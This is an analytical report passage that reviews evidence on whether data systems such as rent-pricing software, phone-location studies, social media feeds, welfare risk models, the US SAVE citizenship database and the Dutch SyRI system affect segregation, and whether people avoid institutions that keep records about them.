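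Across all ten areas, rents rose faster between 2019 and 2023 where these companies owned more homes. When neighbourhoods were compared only with others in the same metropolitan area, rents rose more slowly where the companies owned more homes. The companies owned more in fast-growing places such as Dallas and Charlotte, which explains the faster rise in the first comparison without any effect from software.

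Ranade's main finding is that, within a metropolitan area, the link between ownership and rent growth was 5.9 percentage points higher in neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Ranade describes the estimates as the effect of doubling the companies' share, but this is wrong because the formula uses log(1 + share). Doubling the median share, from 0.22 to 0.45, would produce a difference of only about 1 point. Of the 583 neighbourhoods, 44 were majority Black or Hispanic, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Ranade raised the threshold from 50% to 60%.

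The rent figures cover whole zip codes, so neighbouring areas often share a number. Ranade acknowledges that other differences between neighbourhoods could explain the result. The result is a reason to collect data on which buildings use the software, but it is not evidence that the software raises rents more for minority tenants.

### From a decision to an address

Each of these systems could affect residential segregation. A refused mortgage can keep a family out of an area with few homes to rent, and the median Black American's credit score is too low for a conventional mortgage. A false eviction record can push a tenant towards landlords who don't run checks, and a rent increase can force a family to leave.

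But none of these studies measured whether the system changed where people live, and neither did the audits of housing advertisements and language-model advice. The closest evidence is the voucher trial with school ratings, which shows that information on a listing site can change where people live. It does not show that the uneven supply of listings has that effect.

The effect of neighbourhoods on credit records is better documented. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families had moved between the same kinds of places at different ages. The longer children lived in a place where people usually paid their bills, the less often they fell behind on payments as adults, even if they earned no more. Childhood exposure explained more than half of the difference in delinquency between hometowns. The researchers found suggestive evidence that it also contributes to the racial gap.

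## Trends in segregation at home, in daily movement and online

Black and white Americans became less separated by neighbourhood while data systems spread in the United States. Credit scores became standard in mortgage lending in the mid-1990s, and property websites, school ratings and targeted advertising followed over the next twenty years. The fall in segregation is evidence against the claim that these systems have made American neighbourhoods more racially segregated, but other causes may have pushed segregation down, and it might have fallen faster without the systems.

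### Race and neighbourhoods

In *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, Carlson, Logan and Won used census records to trace Black-white segregation in 219 US metropolitan areas. Their index is 0 if every neighbourhood has the area's racial mix and 1 if no neighbourhood is mixed. The average rose from 0.22 in 1900 to 0.74 in 1960, before computerised credit scoring was common, then fell to 0.39 in 2020, about the same as in 1920.

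The dissimilarity index D, which runs from 0 to 100, shows a similar fall. Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, report that D between Black and white residents fell from 77 in 1980 to 55 in 2020. For Hispanic and white residents it stayed near 50 until 2000 and then fell to about 46, and for Asian and white residents it stayed at about 40. But the average Black resident's neighbourhood went from 40% white in 1940 to 34% white in 2020, partly because white people had become a smaller share of the population.

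Some widely quoted figures seem to contradict this fall. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported a finding from a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley, that 81% of US metropolitan regions with at least 200,000 residents were more segregated in 2019 than in 1990. The Othering & Belonging Institute's *Check out these major updates to our groundbreaking Roots of Structural Racism* (2025), which uses the 2020 census, puts the share at more than half of all metropolitan regions.

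The institute uses a different measure, the divergence index, which compares each neighbourhood's racial mix with that of the whole region. It can rise just because a region becomes more diverse. Suppose again that one of a city's two neighbourhoods holds 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so D is 0.6. If group B grows from 5% to 30% of the population and each group stays split between the neighbourhoods as before, D is still 0.6, but the divergence index rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

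A growing share of racial segregation also lies between cities and their suburbs or between one suburb and another. Carlson and colleagues attribute 49% of the segregation that remained in 2020 to these differences, compared with 6% in 1950. Published school ratings could plausibly add to the separation between suburbs, since many suburbs run their own schools. However, multiplying the published averages suggests that separation between suburbs contributed roughly 0.06 to the index in 1960, 0.12 in 2000 and 0.13 in 2020, so most of the growth came before the ratings went online.

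### Income and neighbourhoods

Residential segregation by income rose while segregation between Black and white families fell. Bischoff reports in *Growth in the Residential Segregation of Families by Income, 1970-2009* that the share of families living in middle-income neighbourhoods fell from 65% to 44%. Logan, Foster and colleagues (2020) found in *Income Segregation* that income segregation rose markedly in the 1980s, but after 1990 it rose only for some kinds of family.

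What happened after 2000 depends heavily on how researchers correct the data. The Census Bureau used to ask about income in the census itself, but now uses a smaller yearly survey and pools five years of answers for each neighbourhood. Leung-Gagné and Reardon (2022), in *It is Surprisingly Difficult to Measure Income Segregation*, show that small samples make neighbourhoods look more different than they are, while misreported incomes and pooled years make them look more alike. If segregation is the share of all variation in income that lies between neighbourhoods, data from a single year give on average:

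measured segregation = r × true segregation × (n − 1)/n + 1/n

Here r is the reliability of the reported incomes and n is the number of households sampled in each neighbourhood. If true segregation is 0.20, the measured value is 0.17 with r = 0.8 and n = 100, but 0.21 with r = 0.9 and n = 25.

The estimated trend in income segregation depends on which errors are corrected. Between 2000 and 2005–09, segregation in the 116 largest metropolitan areas rose by 5.0% without correction, by 1.5% after correcting for small samples, and by 23.4% after correcting for all three errors. The last figure assumes that r is 0.75, the middle of a wide range of published estimates. With the same corrections, segregation then fell, and by 2014–18 it was about 5% above its 1990 level.

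Leung-Gagné and Reardon can't fully explain this path. Income segregation fell in the 1990s, when inequality was rising fast, and jumped after 2000, when inequality rose only a little. Home-seekers were moving online during the jump, but there was also a housing boom, so the timing alone doesn't show that online search caused it. GreatSchools spread its ratings across the country between 2006 and 2012, mostly while income segregation was falling. The rollout study may still be right that the ratings drew richer households towards high-scoring schools, because a national trend combines many causes, some of which work in opposite directions.

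Income segregation also has a good explanation that doesn't involve data systems. *American neighborhoods are segregated by income* (McKay, 2025) describes a model by the economist Alessandra Fogli and her co-authors. When graduates' pay rises, parents have more reason to live where children do well at school. Builders can't add enough homes there, so prices rise and only the richest families can afford to move in. In the model, this sorting accounts for about 30% of the growth in US income inequality between 1980 and 2010.

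Trends in racial and income segregation have also diverged elsewhere. Boston Indicators (2025) found that Greater Boston was becoming less segregated by race and more segregated by income. In England and Wales, Gemma Catney and colleagues (2023) found that neighbourhoods had become more ethnically mixed over three decades. *Socioeconomic segregation in European capital cities* (Sako Musterd and colleagues, 2017) compared twelve cities in 2001 and 2011 and concluded that socioeconomic segregation had increased. The cities include Oslo and Stockholm, where the state keeps a full population register, and London, where it does not. But they also differ in inequality, welfare and housing, which the study treats as the main causes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a register.

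### Daily contact, measured from phone locations

Researchers measure daily contact using location records that phone apps have sent to data companies. These records don't include race or income, so researchers infer where the owner lives from the phone's location at night, then guess the owner's racial or income group from the home.

*Estimating experienced racial segregation in US cities using large-scale GPS data* (Athey, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied more than 17 million phones in 366 metropolitan areas. It classed owners as white if most residents of their home's grid square, about 150 metres wide, were white, so a Black person living in a mostly white square counts as white. *Mobility patterns are associated with experienced income segregation in large US cities* (Moro, Calacci and colleagues, 2021) began with 4.5 million phones in 11 large metropolitan areas and assigned each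 owner the median income of the census block group around their home.

*Human mobility networks reveal increased segregation in large cities* (Nilforoshan, Looi and colleagues, 2022) made the most precise guess of phone owners' economic status. It matched each phone to the nearest address in a property database and used that home's estimated rent on Zillow as a sign of the owner's status. The data cover 9.6 million people in 382 metropolitan areas.

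People encounter a wider mix of others in their daily movements than in their home neighbourhoods. Athey and colleagues compared how often people from mostly white squares and people from mostly non-white squares were near people from mostly white squares. The gap was 46 percentage points in the places people actually went, compared with 61 points if everyone had stayed in their own neighbourhood. The groups mixed most in shops, restaurants and entertainment venues, and less in churches and schools. Nilforoshan and colleagues found that economic segregation in daily encounters was 38% lower than a residential measure suggests. Close to home, however, people crossed paths mainly with neighbours of similar status.

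Segregation by economic status was 67% higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in those with fewer than 100,000 people. Nilforoshan and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of places to go in large areas. The average resident of a very large area had 22 times as many restaurants within ten kilometres, and those restaurants differed more in how well-off their customers were. Areas whose shopping centres lay between rich and poor neighbourhoods were much less segregated. Athey and colleagues found that in denser areas daily racial isolation was lower relative to residential isolation. The two studies' results are compatible because Nilforoshan and colleagues measured the level of separation by economic status, while Athey and colleagues measured how far daily life reduces separation by race.

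Moro and colleagues also found that people who visited many different places were less segregated by income than people who kept returning to a few. That fits the simulation in which an app recommending familiar restaurants raised segregation. But the researchers did not record which apps people used, and people who explore a city may differ in other ways.

All three studies leave people out. Moro and colleagues dropped anyone who lacked a stable home or worked night shifts, which would exclude the night-shift worker in the first section's example. Nilforoshan and colleagues started with nearly 92 million users and kept about a tenth, because they needed at least 500 location records, a recognisable home and a rent estimate for each. Athey and colleagues weighted their sample by neighbourhood, which corrects for areas with too few phones but not for differences between the people sampled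 and their neighbours. Being near someone is also a weak form of contact, yet a diner counts as equally exposed to the cook and to a friend across the table.

The data in these studies come from 2016 and 2017, so they do not show a trend. The best evidence of change comes from the pandemic. Takahiro Yabe and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral changes during the COVID-19 pandemic decreased income diversity of urban encounters*, found that encounters in four US cities became 15% to 30% less diverse by income. The decrease lasted until at least late 2021, although people were by then travelling about as much as before the pandemic. A change that large would make it hard to detect any effect from years of growth in data systems.

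Newer studies cover more places and look for causes. Renninger, O'Clery and Arcaute (2024), in *American cities are defined by isolated rings and pockets*, found that the most common pattern in US cities is for residents of a rich or poor neighbourhood to encounter little diversity at home or elsewhere. In Spain, *pySpainMobility* (2025) reports that people from low-income areas travel shorter distances and to fewer parts of the country than people from high-income areas. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) calculates Moro's index weekly to study the effects of free bus fares in Boston and the congestion charge in New York. A similar before-and-after comparison could test the effect of a change to a recommendation app, if the app's owner disclosed when and where the change was made.

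This research required large pooled datasets. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Susan Athey works, she got access to a company's pooled phone records before looking for an important question to answer with them. Privacy protection can also make segregation harder to measure. The Census Bureau publishes neighbourhood incomes only in bands, so Leung-Gagné and Reardon had to estimate the missing detail with a statistical model. But measuring segregation does not require permanent files on named people. The Spanish study uses official open data on flows between areas, which is enough to compare where residents of richer and poorer areas travel, though not to see who shares a restaurant.

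### Political news on Facebook and Instagram

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied the same isolation measure to news audiences in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011). They found that in 2009 the news sites conservatives visited had audiences 7.5 percentage points more conservative than the sites liberals visited. This was less separation than they found among neighbours, colleagues or relatives.

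Around the 2020 US election, Meta let a group of academics study Facebook and Instagram using internal data. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used data on 208 million American users to compare the political news posted by a user's friends, pages and groups with what appeared in the user's feed and what the user then clicked on or shared. The political news of liberals and conservatives overlapped less at each step. News from pages and groups was more segregated than news from friends. Segregation was higher than in earlier studies of web browsing, but this does not establish a trend, because the study covered only political news on one platform.

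Three experiments altered the feeds of consenting users for three months to test whether this separation changes people's opinions. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that about half of what the median user saw came from like-minded sources and 15% from sources on the other side. For part of a sample of about 23,000 users, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. This did not measurably change users' hostility towards the other party, the extremity of their views or their belief in false claims.

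Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the other two experiments. In one, users saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm ranked highest. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw more content from moderate friends. In the other, Facebook users saw no reshared posts, so they saw less political news and knew less about the news. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election and also found effects on polarisation close to zero.

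These results are strong evidence that a few months of a different feed would not have made Americans less hostile to each other in 2020. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because the users had already spent years on the platforms and everyone around them kept the old feed. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) studied longer-run trends and found that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least, so social media can hardly be its main cause.

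Meta also controlled the conditions of the research. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but objected that the academics depended on Meta for data and for knowledge of how its systems worked. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed that Meta had changed its ordinary algorithm during the experiment, as an emergency measure for the election, and that views of untrustworthy news fell by at least 24%. The comparison group was therefore not using Facebook's normal feed. This matters most for the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did.

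Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change attitudes, without the company's cooperation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, volunteers who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Nyhan's team had changed how much users saw from their own side, whereas Piccardi's changed how much hostility they saw, so hostility may affect attitudes more than separation does.

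In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made users' opinions on several current issues more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was switched off. Meta's experiments only switched its own algorithm off, so they could have missed this kind of effect. However, X's algorithm did not measurably increase hostility between the parties.

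## Surveys of people who are watched

Location trails and click records show where people went and what they read, but not why someone stayed away from a clinic. Researchers mostly have to ask people for their reasons, and the answers depend on how the question is worded and who is willing to talk.

### Avoiding institutions that keep records

In 2009 the sociologist Alice Goffman described young men in a poor Philadelphia neighbourhood who avoided hospitals and regular jobs because they feared arrest. Officers told her they checked the names on hospital admission records, though the legal scholar Steven Lubet later disputed her account. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, Brayne (2014) named this pattern "system avoidance" and tested whether a similar one appears in national survey data.

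She used Add Health, a survey that has followed a national sample of Americans since they were at school in the mid-1990s. Her main analysis covers 15,170 of them, interviewed in 2001 and 2002 at ages 18 to 26. For 8.5%, the most serious contact with the justice system was being stopped and questioned by police. Another 5.1% had been arrested but not convicted, 4.7% convicted but not jailed, and 1.2% jailed. Interviewers asked respondents whether in the past year they had gone without medical care they thought they needed, whether they had a checking account, and whether they were working or studying.

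Brayne adjusted for education, race, family background, and people's own reports of drug use, theft and violence, and also for health insurance when analysing medical care. People with any police or court contact had 31% higher odds of going without needed care, 19% higher odds of having no bank account and 31% higher odds of neither working nor studying. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 31% higher odds would raise a rate of 22% to 27%. The paper gives 30% instead of 27%, which does not match its odds ratio.

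People who had dealt with the police might simply withdraw from everything. Brayne therefore also looked at volunteering and religious groups, which people can usually join without showing identification. She compared people who had been arrested, convicted or jailed with people of similar background and behaviour who had not:

| | Arrested, convicted or jailed | Similar people | Difference in points, with 95% margin |
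|---|---|---|---|
| Went without needed medical care | 32.1% | 28.2% | 3.9 ± 3.7 |
| No bank account | 41.0% | 30.1% | 10.9 ± 3.7 |
| Neither working nor studying | 15.7% | 12.6% | 3.1 ± 2.7 |
| No volunteering | 74.8% | 75.3% | −0.5 ± 3.5 |
| No religious group | 83.7% | 81.8% | 1.8 ± 3.1 |

(The margins come from the paper's standard errors, and one difference is slightly off because of rounding.) Only the first three differences are statistically significant, as Brayne expected. But the margins are wide, and only the gap in bank accounts is clearly larger than the gaps in volunteering and religious activity. People may have withdrawn from religious groups about as much as from work and study.

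She also followed the same people over time, which removes the effect of lasting traits such as impulsiveness. Those who were arrested, convicted or jailed for the first time between two interviews had 48% higher odds of starting to go without needed care and 41% higher odds of no longer having a job. In a second national survey, people in the same situation had 90% higher odds of no longer having a bank account. This method can't remove the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, such as the loss of a home.

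It is harder to show that people stayed away out of fear. Employers often reject applicants with criminal records, so people with records may be out of work because they were turned away, not because they avoided employers. People who had only been stopped by police are a better test, because a stop creates no conviction for an employer to find. They had 33% higher odds of going without medical care, but did not differ significantly in whether they had a bank account or were in work or study. Brayne also found no link between police contact and the use of food stamps, although US police had used that programme to catch people. Between 1997 and 2006, officials in Operation Talon arrested more than 10,000 people with outstanding warrants by phoning them and inviting them to a welfare office on a pretext. Perhaps people who need food apply despite the risk. Add Health had no question about fear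 of being traced through records, and Brayne acknowledges that such data cannot be used to test the motive directly.

*Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) used the same survey and found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour. According to a summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, avoidance tended to be stronger in mostly minority communities. People the police had stopped were also more likely to attend political rallies or contact officials, so being watched does not make everyone withdraw from public life.

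Avoiding these institutions separates people socially because institutions are where people meet others unlike themselves and gain access to the wider economy. Someone who works for cash and has no bank account has fewer colleagues and builds no credit history, so lenders will later have little information about them. Police contact is more common among poor and Black Americans, so even if everyone reacted to it the same way, these groups would lose more of their ties to hospitals, employers and colleges. None of these surveys measured whether people who avoided institutions mixed with a narrower range of people.

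### Immigrant families in the United States

In December 2018 the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, asked 1,950 adults in immigrant families whether they or a relative had avoided public benefits in the past year because of immigration concerns. About one in seven said yes. The government was then planning a rule that would count more kinds of benefit against applicants for permanent residence. It dropped the rule in 2021, but the Urban Institute's *Mixed Status Families and Immigrant Families with Children Continued Avoiding Safety Net* (2024) reports that some immigrant families were still avoiding benefits in 2023.

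Fear of data sharing has since gained a more concrete basis. In June 2025 the government gave the Department of Homeland Security personal data on non-citizens enrolled in Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. A court temporarily blocked this in the states that had sued, but a ruling in December allowed immigration authorities to receive some of the data (Olgin, 2026, *New data-sharing rules for Medicaid cause fears among patients who are immigrants*).

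Between those two events, from 28 August to 20 October 2025, KFF (2025) and the New York Times surveyed 1,805 immigrant adults. Of these, 12% said that in the previous year they had held back from applying for government help with food, housing or medical costs so as not to draw attention to their own or a relative's immigration status, up from 8% in 2023. The share rose from 27% to 46% among those who were probably undocumented, and from 11% to 18% among parents. Of all the immigrants surveyed, 51% were somewhat or very concerned that health providers would share patients' information with immigration officers.

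The undocumented group had only 151 people, giving a margin of error of 10 points either way. Federal law also bars undocumented adults from most of these programmes, so some of the 46% may not have given up anything they were eligible for, though their children are often citizens who qualify.

The wording of a question can greatly change the result. In the same survey, 14% of immigrants said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January over immigration concerns. But when KFF asked people whether they had skipped or postponed care in the past year, and then why, only 5% of all immigrants cited immigration concerns, while 18% cited cost or lack of insurance. The 14% includes relatives, which explains part of the gap. People may also have several reasons for missing an appointment, and asking about only one will make it look more important.

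People may also stay away because they fear meeting an officer more than being recorded. For *Immigrant Families Express Worry as They Prepare for Policy Changes*, Bernstein, Gonzalez and Guelespe (2025) surveyed adults aged 18 to 64 in immigrant families from 4 to 22 December 2024. They asked how much people worried about seven activities because "you do not want to draw attention to your immigration status" or a relative's. In families with at least one undocumented member, 30% worried some or a lot about visiting a doctor's office or clinic and 32% about sending children to school or daycare. But 44% worried about driving, which can lead to a traffic stop, and 22% about religious services or community events, where nobody has to show papers. Fear of records can explain only part of this worry. The two fears have probably overlapped more since early 2025, when the government ended its guidance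 limiting immigration arrests at hospitals and schools.

### Stated avoidance and enrolment records

In the KFF survey, 42% of immigrants who were probably undocumented said they had stopped taking part in a food, housing or health programme since January 2025. Enrolment records can also show how far people act on their fears. In 2025 California still let undocumented adults join Medi-Cal, its Medicaid programme, through an expansion whose enrollees were mostly undocumented. UCLA LPPI's *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California* finds that adult enrolment in the expansion grew by 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and fell by 4.8% in the second, when arrests more than tripled.

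The fall came to about 70,000 people. The researchers estimate that 33,400 of them would have left anyway, judging by the trend among other Medi-Cal members, and that immigration officers had arrested up to 13,700. That leaves 22,900 people, or about 1.6% of those enrolled in June, who might have left out of fear. Some of them could have left for other reasons, such as rising wages or the governor's proposal in May to freeze enrolment for undocumented adults from 2026.

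The two figures measure different things. KFF asked about several programmes across the country, new members in California may have replaced some who left, and a frightened person can stay enrolled but stop seeing a doctor. Even so, the gap between 42% and 4.8% is strong evidence that what people say about withdrawing is a poor guide to how many leave a programme. The small fall in food stamp use among Hispanic households under Secure Communities also suggests that the effect is real but much smaller than the survey answers imply.

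A newer fact sheet from the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, *Avoiding Public Programs Due to Immigration Concerns Associated with Worse Access* (2026), links avoidance of public programs among low-income immigrants in California to worse access to care and to insecure food and housing. This does not show that avoidance caused the hardship, because people in greater hardship need help more often and so have more chances to avoid it.

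### Worry and harm by income and race

Mary Madden, Michele Gilman and colleagues studied poor Americans in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* (2017), using a telephone survey of 3,000 adults from the winter of 2015–16. The survey oversampled people with household incomes below $20,000. In that group, 52% were very concerned about not knowing what information others collected about them or how it was used, compared with 37% in households with incomes of at least $100,000. The gap was larger for concern about the loss or theft of financial information, at 60% against 38%.

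Madden and colleagues argue that poorer people are also more exposed. They were more likely to depend on a phone to go online and less likely to limit who could see their posts. An employer, college or police force that searches social media may then judge them by their friends as well as by their own behaviour. The survey measured people's habits and worries, but not how often anyone lost a job or a college place because of such a search.

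In a Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 US adults in June 2019, about six in ten Black adults believed that the government tracked all or most of what they did online or on their phones, compared with about four in ten white adults. Black adults were also more likely to say that someone had taken over their email or social media account in the past year. These takeovers are a privacy harm, but thieves commit them, so they provide little evidence about scoring by banks or welfare offices.

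### Support for data-based government

Outside the United States, surveys often find that most people accept large state data systems. In 2019 the State of Aadhaar project surveyed more than 160,000 people in India about Aadhaar, the national identity number that Jharkhand linked to food rations. It found that 92% were satisfied with Aadhaar and that 0.8% had lost a major welfare benefit for reasons connected with it. About two thirds of those who had lost a benefit still said they were satisfied. The project's funder, Omidyar Network India, invests in digital technology. If 0.8% of the whole population had lost a major benefit, that would be more than ten million people, so average satisfaction can be high while a minority is seriously harmed.

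In China, Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users in 2018 about social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and firms for their conduct. About 80% approved and 1% disapproved. Support was higher among richer, better-educated and urban people. Respondents in a dictatorship may hide their objections, but ignorance also raises approval. Support fell when Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told Chinese students that the state could use these systems for repression.

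Europeans tend to trust public bodies with their personal details more than they trust companies. In a 2019 survey of about 35,000 people by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, 41% did not want to share any of the listed details with private companies, compared with 23% for public administration. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024 and found that 39% were concerned about police use of facial recognition. The figure was 57% among Black people and 52% among Asian people, the two groups with the higher false match rates in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

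In May 2023, 71% of Americans surveyed by Pew said they were concerned about how the government used the data it collected about them, up from 64% in 2019. Their views also depend on what the data is used for. NLIHC, a US housing coalition, reports a poll in which most adults said officials should not use Medicaid data to find immigrants for deportation. An immigrant rights coalition helped produce the poll, so its wording may have favoured this result, but the poll covers a specific link between two agencies, which general questions about trust do not.

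### Who answers and what they know

People who avoid institutions may avoid surveys too. If p is the true share of people who avoid benefits, and they answer surveys k times as often as everyone else, the measured share is:

measured share = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If 20% of people avoid benefits and are half as likely as others to answer a survey, the survey will find only 11%. KFF weighted its sample by country of origin, age and citizenship, but weighting cannot correct for differences in fear among people who are alike in all three. Brayne similarly points out that Add Health itself keeps detailed records on its members, so it may have lost the people who most wanted to avoid being recorded.

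Missing answers can also distort official counts. In Texas, where hospitals must ask patients about their immigration status, the number of patients recorded as undocumented has fallen. The Dallas Observer's *Fearing ICE, Undocumented Immigrants Are Avoiding Medical Care* notes that this may be because fewer patients are answering the question.

Those who do answer often can't tell which system affected them. In Pew's 2019 survey, 78% of Americans said they understood very little or nothing about what the government did with the data it collected. Applicants rejected by a landlord rarely learn whether the reason was a credit file, an eviction record or a score. CHCF, a Californian health foundation, found that fears about enforcement, data sharing and benefit rules were leading many undocumented residents to delay care, and that most had little accurate information about coming changes to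 Medi-Cal.

People can change their behaviour because of mistaken beliefs about surveillance. Brayne cites a 2008 study by Rourke O'Brien of US welfare recipients who avoided banks because they thought caseworkers could see their accounts and stop their payments, even in states that did not ask for bank records. If a government cuts a link between two databases, people may therefore behave much as before until they hear about the change and believe it. In WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE*, a mother whose disabled children depend on Medicaid says the data sharing makes her anxious every day, although everyone in her family is in the country legally.

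## Case reports and court rulings

Survey respondents who lost a benefit or a home because of a database can seldom say which database it was. Judges, regulators and journalists can sometimes find out, because they can demand internal documents or obtain leaked ones.

### The SAVE citizenship database

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system, which officials first used to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005. Until 2025, an official could look up only one person at a time and needed that person's immigration number, which most people born in the country don't have.

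In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to help states find non-citizens on their voter rolls. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes three changes DHS made to SAVE that May. DHS linked it to the Social Security Administration's master file, extended it to people who are citizens by birth, and let states upload whole lists of voters.

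A state now enters each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number into SAVE. If the master file does not confirm that the voter is a citizen but an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, and an analyst reviews any case that remains open. If no immigration number is available, the automatic search ends, and the state must supply more information or ask the voter for proof.

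These checks mainly put naturalised citizens at risk. An immigrant who gets a Social Security number and later becomes a citizen does not have to report the change until they replace the card or claim a benefit, so the file may still list them as foreign. DHS warned in privacy reviews in July and September 2025 that such gaps could produce false results.

Swenson and Hussein (2026), in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, report that at least 25 states ran at least 67 million registrations through the enlarged SAVE system. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) instead lists more than 65 million voters in 26 states whom SAVE confirmed as citizens and 28,635 (about one in 2,300) whom it flagged as possible non-citizens.

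Nobody has published a national count of how many flagged voters were citizens. In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that 25% of flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, and Texas did not dispute this in court. If the same share applied everywhere, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 7,200 citizens, or one voter in 9,000. Naturalised citizens make up about a tenth of eligible voters, so roughly one in 900 of them would have been affected. Data from one county isn't enough to establish a national rate, and the other 75% in Travis County may include citizens who had not yet shown proof.

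According to a letter from Texas's chief election official, Jane Nelson, quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026), counties had obtained citizenship documents from some of the voters SAVE flagged, but had also found people whom a registrar had mistakenly added to the rolls even though they had stated on the form that they were not citizens.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the enlarged system violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make rules. Four naturalised citizens whom Texas had asked to prove their citizenship gave the District Court sworn statements. Two had kept their registrations by sending documents, but the other two's registrations were still cancelled when they made their statements. The judge did not decide a separate claim that the data were too inaccurate to be lawful. The ruling therefore establishes that the agencies linked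 the records unlawfully and that this harmed some citizens, but it gives no error rate.

The Department of Justice replied that SAVE never reports that someone is not a citizen, only that it can't confirm their citizenship, and that states decide what to do next. It also argued that a 1996 law obliges DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship and overrides the privacy laws. The department is right about the wording of SAVE's results, but under DHS's standard agreement, states are to ask for proof from every voter whose citizenship SAVE does not confirm.

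DHS switched the new features off after the June ruling. In July a Florida judge ordered it to restore some of them for four states, under a settlement of an earlier lawsuit. An appeals court voted two to one against suspending the June ruling. EPIC's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*, a press release from one of the plaintiffs, presents this as upholding the ruling, but the appeals court decided only that the government was unlikely to win.

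On 25 September the Supreme Court let DHS use the whole system again while the appeal continues. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but lets them check individuals. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the majority objected that the June ruling prevented these individual checks too. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the majority had ignored the risk to recently naturalised citizens.

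The Supreme Court did not decide whether the system is lawful, and no final ruling had been reported by early December 2026. SAVE has uses well beyond voter rolls. Federal agencies had submitted more than 298 million requests by the summer, many of them to check benefit claims. NPR reports that the government is also compiling lists of adult citizens in each state.

### SyRI and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

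Dutch public bodies used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. A 2014 law let them combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefits, housing, education and debts. For each project, an agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It then re-identified the people the model had flagged, and inspectors decided whom to investigate.

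The government used SyRI only in particular neighbourhoods, such as two poor districts of Rotterdam, so it never examined people with similar records in richer areas. It did not tell residents that it had analysed their data or produced a risk report on them. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the projects had not uncovered any fraud.

Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the SyRI law in court. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had not published the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside could check how the model selected people. The court saw a danger of discrimination by income or migrant background because the projects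 targeted poor areas, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

The government argued that SyRI only compared facts it already held, that a risk report had no legal effect without further investigation, and that publishing the model would help fraudsters avoid it. The court said it could not verify the government's description of the system. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. In 2024 parliament passed a new law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

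In the childcare-benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Many had to repay their whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority's records included nationality, which it copied from the population register. In 2018 the authority still held the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although the register had stopped recording them in 2014.

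The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality in two unlawful ways. A risk model that selected applications for checking used non-Dutch nationality as an indicator. Staff also searched by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. For example, suspicions about some Ghanaian applicants led them to pull the records of Ghanaian applicants in general. The regulator called both practices discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. The tax authority used a recorded trait directly, whereas the language questions in Rotterdam's later welfare model were a proxy.

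Nationality was only one part of the scandal. Many cases began when investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped payments to all its clients. Low income also raised a family's risk score. No inquiry has established how many parents the tax authority would have left alone if its model had ignored nationality. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 put much of the blame on the rule that a small mistake could cost a family the whole allowance. The highest administrative court had upheld that rule until 2019. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families officials investigated, but the rule would still have applied to them.

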